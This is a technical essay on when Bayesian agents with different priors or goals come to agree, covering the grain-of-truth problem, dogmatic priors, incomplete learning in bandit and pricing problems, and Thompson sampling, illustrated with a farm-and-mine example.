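This is an instance of the grain-of-truth problem from game theory. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game come close to playing a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing policy alone. They assumed that each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to the policies the others actually follow. But each player plays a best response to its beliefs about the others, so the set of policies the players consider has to include the best responses to beliefs about which policies in that set the others follow.

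*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Suppose each player considers only policies of the form "cooperate until round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever", including the version that never defects first. The best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defect forever. This is one of the policies the players consider, so each player's prior contains a grain of truth.

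Suppose the list also includes tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. After both players have defected, a patient player that thinks tit for tat likely enough should cooperate once. It gets 0 instead of 1/4 in that round, but if its opponent is playing tit for tat, it can then get 3/4 in every later round. Neither tit for tat nor any policy on the original list would do this. The best response is therefore not on the list, and a player that considers only the listed policies gives probability zero to the behaviour of an opponent that plays it. The game theorist John Nachbar showed that this difficulty is general. As Miller and Sanchirico summarise his result, nothing guarantees that the best responses to a countable set of policies lie within the set.

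Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein found a way around this in 2016, using an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. The oracle answers whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even when the program itself consults the oracle. A program could query the oracle about whether its own output is more likely to be 1 or 0, then output the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random with equal chances. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle's definition allows either answer.

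With such an oracle, a program can calculate a mixture over the list of all environments that oracle-using programs can compute. It can also calculate the best response to that mixture. An agent that reasons over this list is therefore on it, and two such agents can give each other's behaviour positive probability. The oracle is not computable either, though a program can approximate it in the limit.

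*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that treat themselves as part of the world they are predicting. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent's own behaviour. The paper reports that these agents have a grain of truth even though their hypotheses include every computable universe. Their prior also favours universes in which agents resemble each other, since a program that describes two similar agents can be shorter than one that describes two unrelated ones. These constructions show that agents of equal power can predict each other consistently, but they don't guarantee this for real agents, which have to compute their forecasts.

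### When goals shape the prior

Besides wishful thinking, an agent's goals and prior can be linked because a single process produces both. Meulemans and colleagues describe how developers usually build AI agents from language models. Developers first train a model to make predictions, then use it as the starting point for a policy that they train further with rewards. Because the further training alters the same model, it can change both what the agent tends to pursue and what the agent would predict.

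Suppose developers make two copies of one model and reward one for farming and the other for mining. If training changes only how much weight each copy gives to hypotheses that both still consider possible, the effect on their beliefs fades as they see the same data. This can also happen across a large population. In *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, Stewart and Nielsen describe a result of Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld about all the priors formed by mixing a finite number of mutually absolutely continuous ones. The opinions of everyone with such a prior merge together, so even the largest disagreement between any two of them shrinks toward zero. For example, suppose a mine is either rich or poor, and a group of agents has prior probabilities of a rich mine ranging from 0.01 to 0.99. After two days of ore and eight barren days,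 no two of them are more than about 0.024 apart.

Training could also remove a hypothesis altogether. Suppose both copies began with P's prior for the three kinds of mine, and rewards for farming removed the middling mine from one copy's hypotheses. If the mine is middling, the copies' forecasts will polarise, however much data they share. This would be a preference-driven divergence if training both copies for the same goal would have left them with the same hypotheses.

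Goals might also make compatible priors incompatible later. Nielsen and Stewart mention the philosopher Isaac Levi's theory, in which the evidence an agent accepts depends partly on how it values information, and an agent can sometimes revise its prior without learning anything new. They expect consensus to be even less likely among such agents, since their priors could start out compatible and not stay that way.

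## Predictions when the agents choose their own actions

When agents choose their own actions, what they observe depends on what they do. A works on the farm and sees harvests, while B works at the mine and sees ore or bare rock. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem assumes a common sequence of observations, so we have to restate it before applying it to A and B.

### Forecasts that depend on a policy

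An environment gives the probability of each observation, given the history so far and the agent's latest action. A policy gives the probability of each action, given the history so far. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* multiplies the two to get the probability of a whole history. If an agent with policy π takes actions a₁, a₂, … in environment ν and makes observations e₁, e₂, …, then

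ν^π(a₁e₁a₂e₂ …) = π(a₁) × ν(e₁ | a₁) × π(a₂ | a₁e₁) × ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) × …

For example, suppose the mine is rich and an agent tosses a fair coin each morning to decide whether to dig or farm. The probability that it digs on the first day, finds ore, and farms on the second day is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2.

An agent that doesn't know its environment uses a Bayesian mixture, ξ, which averages over all the environments it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. The agent's forecast of its own future, ξ^π, depends on its policy π as well as its beliefs. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) uses the same construction for repeated games, where a player's forecast combines its beliefs about its opponents' strategies with its own strategy. Two players with the same beliefs about an opponent can therefore expect very different games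 if their own strategies differ.

If A plans to farm forever and B plans to dig forever, the distance between their forecasts of their own futures is 1, even if they agree completely about the farm and the mine. To find out whether their world models differ, we have to compare their forecasts under the same policy, such as what each would expect from a week of digging. We can make this comparison for any policy, and the agents may agree about some policies and disagree about others.

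### What an agent learns from its own actions

On-policy prediction means forecasting what follows from the actions an agent takes, and off-policy prediction means forecasting what would follow from actions it doesn't take. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem applies to on-policy prediction. Suppose the true environment is μ and the agent's prior gives μ a positive probability w. For any policy π, the mixture ξ^π then gives every history at least w times its true probability, because the policy contributes the same factors to both. So ξ^π merges with μ^π, with probability one when π chooses the actions.

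The environment can change over time, and Meulemans and colleagues point out that it can include other agents that are also learning. They also cite a bound on the agent's total prediction loss. The bound is proportional to the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the prior probability the agent gave the true environment, so it is only twice as large for a prior of one in a million as for a prior of one in a thousand.

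If an agent can forecast what its policy will lead to, it can also tell how good the policy is. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the total variation distance between two forecasts is d, the values calculated from them differ by at most d. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses this bound to prove on-policy value convergence, which means that the value the agent expects from its own policy converges to the policy's true value.

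Weak merging is enough for an agent's values to converge if the agent never needs to look more than some fixed number of steps ahead, such as the 44 days in the earlier example. But if an agent gives day t a weight of 1/t², the period that contains 99% of the remaining weight is about 99 times the agent's age, so after 100 days it has to look about 9,900 days ahead. Weak merging then no longer guarantees that its values converge, although full merging still does.

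On-policy value convergence doesn't imply that the agent has found a good policy. If A farms every day, it correctly expects 0.6 from each day's farming, but it continues to expect 0.5 from a day's digging. If the mine is rich, the true expected value of digging is 0.8, so A gets 0.2 a day less on average than it would by digging.

An agent can learn about a policy it follows only some of the time. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove a version of this called almost on-policy convergence. Roughly, if the agent always gives each action at least some fixed fraction of the probability that another policy gives it, the agent's forecasts for that other policy also converge to the truth, over any fixed number of steps. For example, an agent that rolls a die each morning and digs if it gets a six will learn what would happen if it dug every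 day. This could take a very long time. If something happens only after ten days of digging in a row, the agent has to roll ten sixes in a row to see it, and the chance of that in any given ten days is about 1 in 60 million.

### Learning from another agent's records

A could also learn about the mine without going there, by reading B's records. Let h be B's complete history of actions and observations. Write π(h) for the product of all the probabilities that B's policy gave to B's actions, and ν(h) for the product of all the probabilities that environment ν gave to B's observations. The probability of the history is then π(h) × ν(h). If A's prior probability for ν is w(ν), Bayes' rule gives

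P(ν | h) = w(ν) π(h) ν(h) / Σ w(ν′) π(h) ν′(h),

where the sum is over every environment ν′ that A considers possible. Since π(h) is the same in every term, it cancels:

P(ν | h) = w(ν) ν(h) / Σ w(ν′) ν′(h).

This is why A can ignore B's goals when it reads B's records. If B dug for ten days and found ore on eight of them, A's odds that the mine is rich rise by a factor of 4⁶ = 4,096, and the probability it gives to a rich mine rises from 0.5 to 0.9998. A would have reached the same probability if it had dug on those ten days itself.

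If A and B start from the same prior and share everything, their world models are identical, including their forecasts for policies neither has tried.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) rely on the same cancellation in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. Their agent sometimes lets a human mentor choose all its actions for an episode, and it updates on the results as it would on the results of its own actions. Its forecasts of what would happen in an episode under the mentor's policy converge to the truth, even though the mentor takes over less and less often.

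The cancellation requires A to see the whole record, including B's actions. Suppose A learns only that B found ore three times. Three finds multiply the odds on a rich mine by 64 if B dug for three days, but divide them by 4,096 if B dug for twelve. A also has to be sure that B hasn't left out any days, which is harder to assume when B would gain by leaving them out.

The record must also describe the environment that A would face. Meulemans and colleagues define an agent's personal environment as the world combined with the policies of all the other agents in it. A and B are part of each other's personal environments, so those environments can differ. If the miners already at work show B the best seam but would send A to an exhausted one, A can't learn much about its own prospects from B's success.

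### When actions are evidence

The policy terms cancel only if B's choices depend on nothing hidden from A. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. When the expert chooses box 1, an onlooker who didn't know where the prize was should become certain that it is in box 1. The probability of that choice is 1 if the prize is there and 0 if it isn't, so the policy term doesn't cancel.

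An onlooker can infer different things from a choice like this, depending on the chooser's goals. Suppose a geologist has privately told one of the agents whether the mine is rich or poor, and we then see that agent set off to dig. A day's digging is worth 0.8 at a rich mine and 0.2 at a poor one, while farming is worth 0.6 to A and 0.1 to B. A would dig only if the mine were rich, so if we see A dig, we can conclude that it is. We learn nothing about the mine from seeing B dig, because B would dig in either case.

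An onlooker who ignores hidden information can also be badly misled. Suppose that B can smell when there will be ore, and digs only on those days. B might then dig on twenty days and find ore on all of them, even though the mine is poor. If A treats B's choice of days as irrelevant, it will become almost certain that the mine is rich. But when A digs without B's sense of smell, it will find ore on only one day in five. The result about the mentor has the same limitation, since Cohen and colleagues assume that the mentor's choices depend only on the history of actions and observations, but a human mentor usually knows things that the machine doesn't.

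An agent's own choices normally don't raise this problem, because the agent can't act on information it doesn't have. Ortega and colleagues show that if an agent imitating the expert picks box 1 at random and treats that choice as evidence, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. They also simulated a choice between five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The agent imitated an expert who usually picked the best machine. When it treated its own past choices as if they were the expert's, it settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs of twenty rounds. When it learned only from the payouts, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs. These runs are too few to show how common the error is.

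The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe are an exception. They treat themselves as part of the world they are predicting, so they are right to treat their own actions as evidence. If such an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself and finds itself cooperating, it should expect the copy to cooperate too. The agent's hypotheses include its own policy, so the policy terms differ between hypotheses and don't cancel. Its goals affect the evidence directly, since they affect what it does.

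### Actions that neither agent takes

Sharing data can't settle a disagreement if the data are irrelevant to it. Suppose there is also a river that may carry gold. If it does, a day's panning finds gold half the time. A's prior probability of gold is 0.9 and B's is 0.1, so A gives a first day's panning a 0.45 chance of success and B gives it a 0.05 chance. Neither cares about gold, so neither ever pans. For fifty years they share the results of every harvest and every day's digging. These results are equally probable whether or not the river carries gold, so their probabilities of gold are still 0.9 and 0.1.

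Blackwell and Dubins's theorem holds throughout. If we treat the shared records as a single sequence of observations, the agents' forecasts of that sequence merge. Both agents know that neither will pan, so both assign probability zero to every history that includes panning. Their disagreement about what panning would reveal therefore does not add to the distance between their forecasts.

The disagreement lasts only because nothing the agents observe is evidence about the river. If both believed that the river carries gold exactly when the mine is rich, they could learn about both by digging. For such a disagreement to last, the agents have to consider hypotheses that make the same predictions about everything they do but different predictions about something they don't do.

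A and B disagree because their priors differ, not because their preferences do, since they have the same attitude to gold. But the disagreement can last because of their goals. If either of them wanted gold enough to go panning, the results would bring their opinions together.

### The dogmatic prior

A and B have no reason to go near the river. But an agent may also never try something new that would benefit it greatly, because of what it believes would happen. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an extreme example, called the dogmatic prior, for AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI chooses its actions to maximise expected reward under a universal mixture, which gives positive probability to every computable environment.

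Take any computable policy π, such as "farm every day", any universal mixture ξ, and a small number ε > 0. Leike and Hutter define a trap environment T, which behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, T gives it a reward of zero forever. They then define a new mixture:

ξ′ = ½T + (ε/2)ξ.

The two weights add up to less than 1, which their definition of a universal prior allows. After rescaling, T has probability 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has probability ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.1, these are about 0.91 and 0.09.

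While the agent follows π, T and ξ give the same probability to everything it observes. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both weights by the same number, and the agent's probability for the trap does not change. Only a departure from π could provide evidence about the trap. The expected value of departing is 0 under T and at most 1, the highest possible value, under ξ, so overall it is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore keeps following π as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. If its prospects under π become poor enough, it may depart.

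The new mixture is still universal, so it gives positive probability to every computable environment, including the true one. This problem therefore isn't caused by a closed mind in the sense of the previous section. On-policy prediction works as well as before, and the agent learns everything there is to learn about what happens when it follows π.

Leike and Hutter also show that if an agent cares only about a finite number of steps, then for any policy there is a universal prior that makes that policy the only optimal one. This makes it even harder to infer an agent's beliefs or goals from its behaviour. For example, an agent that farms every day may love farming, or it may fear that something bad would happen if it stopped.

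A much weaker suspicion can have the same effect as this prior, which may seem contrived because it gives most of its weight to a trap designed around one particular policy. Suppose A gives probability q to the hypothesis that anyone who digs will never get ore or a harvest again, and otherwise has its usual beliefs. If there is no trap, A can do no better than learn immediately whether the mine is rich or poor. It would then get 0.8 a day from a rich mine, or 0.6 from going back to the farm if the mine is poor. The two are equally likely, so the average is 0.7. Digging is therefore worth at most 0.7 × (1 − q), which is less than the 0.6 from farming whenever q is above 1/7. So if A thinks there is even a 15% chance of a trap, it will stay on the farm forever, and that probability will stay at 15%.

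### Same prior, different goals

A dogmatic prior can keep two agents from reaching the same beliefs even if they have the same goals. Suppose another agent has A's utilities, but gives probability 0.7 to the hypothesis that anyone who *farms* will never get ore or a harvest again. This agent digs, and it will keep digging even if it learns that the mine is poor, because digging is then worth 0.2 a day and farming is worth only 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. If neither agent sees the other's records, A will always fear the mine and the other agent will always fear the farm.

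Suppose instead that A and B have the same prior, which gives probability one half to the trap at the mine. For A, digging is worth at most 0.35, so it farms forever. B gets only 0.1 a day from farming, but can expect 0.5 a day from digging if there is no trap. Digging is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to B, so B goes to the mine. A farms and B goes to the mine whenever the probability they give to a trap is between 1/7 and 0.8.

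If B finds no ore on its first day, the probability it assigns to the trap rises from 1/2 to 2/3. It digs again anyway, because if the trap is real, nothing it does now will make any difference. Suppose there is no trap and the mine is rich. B will eventually find ore, which rules out the trap, and the probability it assigns to finding ore on a given day will approach 0.8. A's probability that it would find ore if it dug tomorrow will stay at 0.25. Their beliefs diverge because their preferences differ. A and B started with identical beliefs, and if farming were worth only 0.1 to A as well, A would also dig and come to agree with B.

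The effect is even stronger if the agents want opposite things. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns an agent that minimises reward into one that maximises it. An agent with A's utilities reversed this way would value a harvest at 0.4 and a life with no ore or harvests at 1. It would hope the trap was real and would go to the mine on the first day.

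A and B diverge only because they don't share their records. If A sees that B has dug and found ore, A's probability for the trap falls to zero. Once A concludes from B's records that the mine is rich, it will leave the farm, since the mine's 0.8 is more than the farm's 0.6. B's records wouldn't help if both agents had believed from the start that any trap was set for A alone. However much ore B found, both would still give the trap a probability of one half. A would stay on the farm and might never learn the truth, but the two agents would agree about what A should expect if it dug.

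## Why an agent may rationally stop learning

In the last example, A stayed on the farm because it feared a trap, but an agent can remain ignorant of the mine without any such fear. Without the trap, we return to the original prior, which gives equal probability to a rich mine (ore on 80% of days) and a poor one (20%). Farming is still worth 0.6 a day to A and 0.1 to B, and neither agent sees the other's records. Nothing is wrong with their prior, since it allows for both kinds of mine, yet A may never find out which kind it is. Economists call this incomplete learning, which means that an agent's beliefs settle short of the truth because it stops collecting the data that would correct them.

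### B digs every day

Even a poor mine gives B an average of 0.2 a day, twice what B gets from farming. Digging is therefore B's best action whatever it believes, and B learns about the mine without trying to. Ten typical days at a rich mine, eight of them with ore, multiply B's odds that the mine is rich by 4,096, and ten typical days at a poor mine divide those odds by the same factor. B's estimate of the daily chance of ore converges to the true value, which is 0.8 for a rich mine and 0.2 for a poor one.

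### An impatient A never digs

A expects 0.5 from its first day of digging and 0.6 from a day on the farm, so it expects to give up 0.1 that day by trying the mine. Whether this is worthwhile depends on A's discount factor δ, the weight it gives to each day relative to the day before.

Suppose that a single day's digging would show A for certain which kind of mine it is. If the mine is poor, A goes back to the farm and has gained nothing. If it is rich, A stays and gains 0.2 a day from then on. The two are equally likely, so A expects to gain 0.1 a day, starting tomorrow. The total is worth

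0.1 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 0.1 × δ/(1 − δ),

which exceeds the cost of 0.1 only if δ is above 0.5. A real day's digging tells A less than this, and no longer trial can be worth more than learning everything on the first day. So if δ is below 0.5, A farms. Farming teaches it nothing about the mine, so it faces the same choice with the same beliefs the next day, and it forecasts ore with probability 0.5 forever.

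### A more patient A may give up too soon

If δ is 0.8, a gain of 1 every day from tomorrow is worth 0.8/0.2 = 4 today. A could dig for one day, then stay for good if it finds ore and go back to the farm if it doesn't. The first day of digging is worth 0.1 less than a day of farming. A finds ore with probability one half, and A's probability that the mine is rich then rises to 0.8. A day's digging is then worth 0.68, or 0.08 more than farming. The plan is worth −0.1 + 0.5 × 4 × 0.08 = 0.06 more than farming every day, so A should try the mine.

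If the first day's digging yields nothing, A's probability that the mine is rich falls to 0.2. A now expects only 0.32 from a second day of digging, 0.28 less than from a day on the farm. Even if that second day showed for certain whether the mine is rich, A would have only a 0.2 chance of gaining an extra 0.2 a day, which is worth 4 × 0.04 = 0.16. This is less than the 0.28 A would lose by digging, so A returns to the farm permanently.

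A's beliefs depend only on how many more days of ore than barren days it has seen. When it has seen more days of ore, digging is better than farming even if only today's reward counts. When the two are equal, A has the same beliefs as at the start, so it digs. A's best policy is to dig until barren days outnumber days of ore by one.

Let h be the probability that this ever happens at a rich mine. The first day is barren with probability 0.2. Otherwise ore goes one ahead, and A quits only if it loses that lead and then falls one behind. Each of these two steps has probability h, so

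h = 0.2 + 0.8h².

The solutions are 1/4 and 1, and the smaller is correct. The probability that A has quit is 0.2 after the first day, 0.232 after the third and 0.242 after the fifth, and it approaches 0.25. So A abandons one rich mine in four, and then forecasts ore with probability 0.32 forever, although the true probability is 0.8. At a poor mine, A is certain to quit, after 1.7 days of digging on average, and again forecasts 0.32, although the true probability is 0.2.

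A has not made a mistake in either case. Before it started, the probability that the mine was rich and A would abandon it was 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, and the probability that the mine was poor and A would abandon it was 0.5. One in five of the mines that such agents abandon is therefore rich, which matches the probability A assigns to its mine being rich when it quits.

Access to B's records would close the gap between their forecasts. A record of ten days, eight of them with ore, would raise A's forecast from 0.32 to 0.799. Even one day of ore in B's logbook would bring A's odds back to even, enough for A to start digging again. Although this example has no trap, the divergence is again driven by preferences, since A would have come to agree with B if it had valued farming as little as B does.

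### What patience changes

We can also work out how long A persists for other discount factors. Let T be the number of days until barren days gain one on days of ore, and let φ be the average of δᵀ at a rich mine, counting δᵀ as zero if this never happens. By the same reasoning as for h, φ = δ(0.2 + 0.8φ²), and at a poor mine the average turns out to be 4φ. Digging until barren days gain one gives A an extra 0.2 a day at a rich mine and costs it 0.4 a day at a poor one. If its current odds on a rich mine are r to 1, this is worth doing when

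0.2 × r × (1 − φ) > 0.4 × (1 − 4φ).

At even odds, the two sides are equal when φ = 1/7, which corresponds to δ ≈ 0.66. Between 0.5 and 0.66, then, a perfect trial would pay but real digging does not. The same formula gives the other rows here:

| A's discount factor | A quits when barren days lead by | Chance A never learns that a rich mine is rich | A's forecast of ore after quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
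| 0.60 | (never digs) | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 1/16 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 1/64 | 0.21 |

Patience makes the error rarer but larger when it happens, because a more patient agent quits only after worse luck. The chance of error approaches zero as δ approaches 1, but it is positive for every δ below 1. Battigalli and Lanzani (2024), in *A Note on Self-confirming Equilibrium and Stochastic Control*, find the same effect of patience in a similar problem, where a safe action always yields 2 and a risky one yields 3 with a probability of either 1/2 or 5/6. A more patient agent has to be surer that the probability is 1/2 before it gives up the risky action.

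### Shopkeepers who never learn what customers will pay

The farm and the mine form a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the payoff of the one it picks. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied this idea to a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price and has a finite set of prices to choose from. According to the summary in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017), he found that even a seller who follows the best possible policy can have a positive probability of never finding the best price. With one known option and one unknown option, learning is certain only if the unknown option stays worth choosing however bad the results have been. For the mine to meet this condition, farming must be worth less than 0.2. If farming is worth between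 0.2 and 0.8, an agent with a discount factor below 1 may miss out on a rich mine for good.

A must either dig or not, but an agent with intermediate options may also fail to learn. *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run* (McLennan, 1984) showed this for a seller who can charge any price in a range. The seller knows that one of two straight lines describes how the probability of a sale falls as the price rises, but not which.

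*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) gives a numerical version. A seller sets a price p between 0.5 and 1.5, and a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p if demand is steep and 0.8 − 0.3p if it is flat. The best price is about 0.78 if demand is steep and 1.33 if it is flat. At a price of exactly 1, the probability is one half in both cases, so the customer's decision is no evidence about whether demand is steep or flat. In later work, McLennan and Simon Loertscher call such a price uninformative.

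Suppose first that the seller cares only about the next sale. If her probability of flat demand is q, her best price is (1.4 − 0.6q)/(1.8 − 1.2q), which equals 1 when q = 2/3. She starts with q = 1/2 and charges 0.92. If the customer refuses, q rises to 0.53, and if the customer buys, it falls to 0.48. As q gets closer to 2/3, the price gets closer to 1, and she learns less from each customer's decision. With these numbers, no decision can raise q above 2/3. So q settles either at 0, where she is certain that demand is steep, or at 2/3.

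A Bayesian's expected future probability always equals her present one, so her chance of ending at 2/3 must be 3/4, because 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. If demand is flat, she can't become certain that it is steep, so she always ends at 2/3 and never learns the truth. If demand is steep, she learns that it is half the time. At a price of 1 she earns 0.5 per customer on average, while the right price would earn her 0.544 if demand is steep and 0.533 if it is flat.

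Here too, whether a seller learns can depend on her goals. A second seller has the same prior but values an unsold unit at 0.5. Since each sale means giving up something worth 0.5 to her, she charges more than the first seller, and never less than 1.02, whatever she believes. At her prices, the sale probabilities given by the two lines always differ by more than 0.01. Harrison and colleagues prove that a seller's beliefs converge to the truth exponentially fast if the gap between these probabilities never falls below some fixed positive amount. The second seller therefore learns which line is right, while the first may charge a price close to 1 forever.

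### Traps that survive some patience

McLennan showed that the seller may fail to learn even if she takes the future into account and chooses her prices optimally. *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2020) extends this result to any finite number of hypotheses. In that paper, a belief is critical if the agent's policy is to take an uninformative action at that belief. An uncertain critical belief is a learning trap if an agent that starts with a different belief has a positive probability of converging to it.

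The seller's example shows how an agent's belief can move toward a trap. When q is close to 2/3, the next customer multiplies its distance from 2/3 by about 1.16 or about 0.84, with nearly equal probability. One step of each kind multiplies the distance by 1.16 × 0.84 ≈ 0.97. The distance therefore tends to shrink, even though the seller expects no change in q on average, because steps get smaller as q gets closer to 2/3.

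Loertscher and McLennan turn this into a test based on the logarithm of the distance from the critical belief. If the logarithm falls on average, in the limit of small distances and from every direction, an agent that starts close enough will probably converge to that belief. If it rises on average from every direction, the chance of convergence is zero. With three or more hypotheses, evidence can also move the agent's beliefs sideways, which increases the distance and makes convergence less likely.

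They then show that, under smoothness conditions, the optimal policy changes only slightly when the discount factor δ rises slightly above zero. An agent that cares a little about the future can therefore fall into the same trap as one that doesn't care about it at all. The argument doesn't extend to very patient agents. When δ is close to 1, charging an almost uninformative price is generally not optimal, so the optimal price jumps from one side of the uninformative price to the other.

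Traps of this kind also require an uninformative action. Loertscher and McLennan expect such actions to be common when each trial has only two possible outcomes, such as a sale or no sale, and an unlikely coincidence when there are more. They mention an important exception, in which the law has fixed a seller's price for many years. She has already ruled out every hypothesis that mispredicts sales at that price. The remaining hypotheses all predict the same sales there, so charging the old price teaches her nothing more once she is free to change it.

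### What beliefs settle on

Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied the general problem of an agent that discounts the future and can give up reward now for information that may raise its reward later. They proved that under general conditions the agent's beliefs converge, but not necessarily to the truth. The best policy leads to complete learning in only some of their cases.

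Battigalli and Lanzani prove a version of this for problems with finitely many actions, outcomes and hypotheses, in which the chances stay the same from one day to the next. They assume that the agent gives the true hypothesis positive probability and has only one optimal policy. The proof has three steps:

1. The agent's probability for each hypothesis is a martingale between 0 and 1, so it converges, like the likelihood ratio in the proof of Blackwell and Dubins's theorem.
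2. Beliefs can stop moving only if the agent's continuing actions give it no more evidence. So all the hypotheses it still considers possible must agree with the truth about what follows from any action that it takes infinitely often.
3. Such actions have no value as experiments in the limit, so the agent must be choosing them for their immediate reward.

If only one action is best for immediate reward at the limit belief, the agent settles on that action. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the agent's action is best given its beliefs, and what it sees when it takes that action confirms those beliefs. For example, A farms because it thinks the mine is probably poor, and the harvests are just what it expected.

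An agent therefore learns the truth if every action that is best for immediate reward at some belief produces observations whose probabilities differ between every two hypotheses. The agent then can't settle on an action that leaves it uncertain. B meets this condition because digging is always its best action and distinguishes a rich mine from a poor one. A doesn't, because farming is sometimes its best action and never distinguishes them.

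### When small experiments are enough

An agent that loses little by experimenting has less reason to stop. In *Optimal Learning by Experimentation*, Aghion, Bolton and colleagues (1991) found that whether an agent eventually gets the highest possible payoff depends crucially on local properties of its payoff function, such as smoothness. They first studied payoffs without random variation, then added noise.

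The importance of the shape is easiest to see without noise, as when a farmer can vary the amount of fertiliser and measure its effect on the harvest exactly. If she knows that the relationship is a cubic curve, she can work out the whole curve, including the best amount, by trying four slightly different amounts close to her usual one, with almost no loss of harvest. But if the curve may have a narrow peak far from her usual amount, small changes won't reveal it. She has to try distant amounts, each of which may lose her much of a harvest, and at some point further trials may not be worth the loss.

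Noise makes small experiments less useful, because it takes many repetitions to detect a small effect. Loertscher and McLennan also point out that when the uninformative action is at the edge of the available range, taking a smaller step away from it typically reduces both the cost and the information gained. If A could dig for a tenth of a day, with a tenth of the chance of finding ore, it would pay a tenth of the cost for roughly a tenth of the information, so splitting the trial into smaller pieces would not make the information much cheaper.

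### How far the error can spread

A's beliefs can stay wrong only where A expects no net gain from correcting them. Suppose a test lowers today's reward by c, would certainly settle some question, and would raise the agent's reward by an expected G a day from tomorrow. An agent that leaves the question open must think that G × δ/(1 − δ) is no more than c. When A quits with δ = 0.8, another day of digging would mean giving up 0.28 of reward, and knowing the truth about the mine would be worth 0.04 a day. Even if that day's digging were a perfect test, A would need to expect a gain of at least 0.07 a day to make it worthwhile.

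The bound applies to A's expected loss, and its actual loss can be larger. If the mine is rich, A loses 0.2 a day forever, which is five times the 0.04 it expected knowledge of the mine to be worth.

A is also wrong only in forecasts about actions it doesn't take, and only when its observations are irrelevant to those forecasts, as with the gold in the river.

### When goals or circumstances change

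A stopped digging because a day's farming was worth 0.6. If it later values farming less, it may have reason to dig again. With δ = 0.8 and a probability of 0.2 that the mine is rich, A goes back to the mine if the value of a day's farming falls below about 0.46. This threshold is well above the 0.32 A expects from a day's digging, because digging also brings information. A fall from 0.6 to 0.5 therefore changes nothing, and A's forecast remains 0.32. If the value falls to 0.4 and the mine is rich, A has a three in four chance of finding this out, and otherwise it gives up again after more bad luck. If the value falls to 0.1, as for B, A digs every day and is certain to learn whether the mine is rich.

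A change in the mine might not help either. If a poor mine becomes rich after A has left, A can't learn this from anything it sees on the farm. Keskin and Zeevi study a related case with a non-Bayesian decision-maker who repeatedly estimates an unknown quantity and acts as though her estimate were certain. They find that she can stay stuck near an uninformative action even if the quantity keeps fluctuating, but that she escapes if it drifts away from the value at which she is stuck and does so faster than a critical rate.

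The most harmful case is a new choice that A can make only once. Suppose the farm floods for good, and A must commit permanently to either the mine or running a ferry worth 0.4 a day. If A could change its mind later, it would try the mine first. Because it can't, it compares the ferry's 0.4 with the 0.32 it expects from the mine and takes the ferry. If the mine is rich, the error that made A lose only 0.2 a day while it farmed now makes it lose 0.4 a day for the rest of its life. B, which values the ferry and the ore as A does but has its own records of the mine, would choose the mine.

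Knowing about the choice in advance might not give A enough reason to test the mine. If A digs on the day before it has to choose, it finds ore with probability 0.32. It would then value the mine at 0.5 a day, 0.1 more than the ferry, so the test is worth 0.32 × 0.1 × 4 ≈ 0.13, but A gives up 0.28 by digging. With a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier is 99 instead of 4, and the same test is worth about 3.2. A patient agent that expects such a choice therefore has good reason to investigate the mine while it still has the farm, even though the result would be of little use if it could keep farming.

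## Exploration that would restore agreement, and its cost

A gave up on the mine because another day's digging would have cost more than A expected to gain from it. If A had kept exploring, it would have learned what B learned, and their different goals would no longer have made their beliefs differ. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards how to act, have designed several agents that explore more than A does.

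The usual standard for these agents is asymptotic optimality, which requires that in every environment an agent considers possible, its expected reward converges to the best it could get from its current position. Agent A fails this standard because after abandoning a rich mine, it earns 0.6 a day forever when it could earn 0.8. The standard concerns only reward, so an agent can meet it while some of its beliefs stay wrong.

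### Thompson sampling

An agent that uses Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if that hypothesis were true. At first, A is equally likely to draw "rich" and dig or to draw "poor" and farm. Barren days make drawing "rich" less likely but never impossible. When barren days outnumber the others by five, A still digs about once in 1,025 days. A therefore keeps returning to the mine, and its forecast converges to the truth whether the mine is rich or poor.

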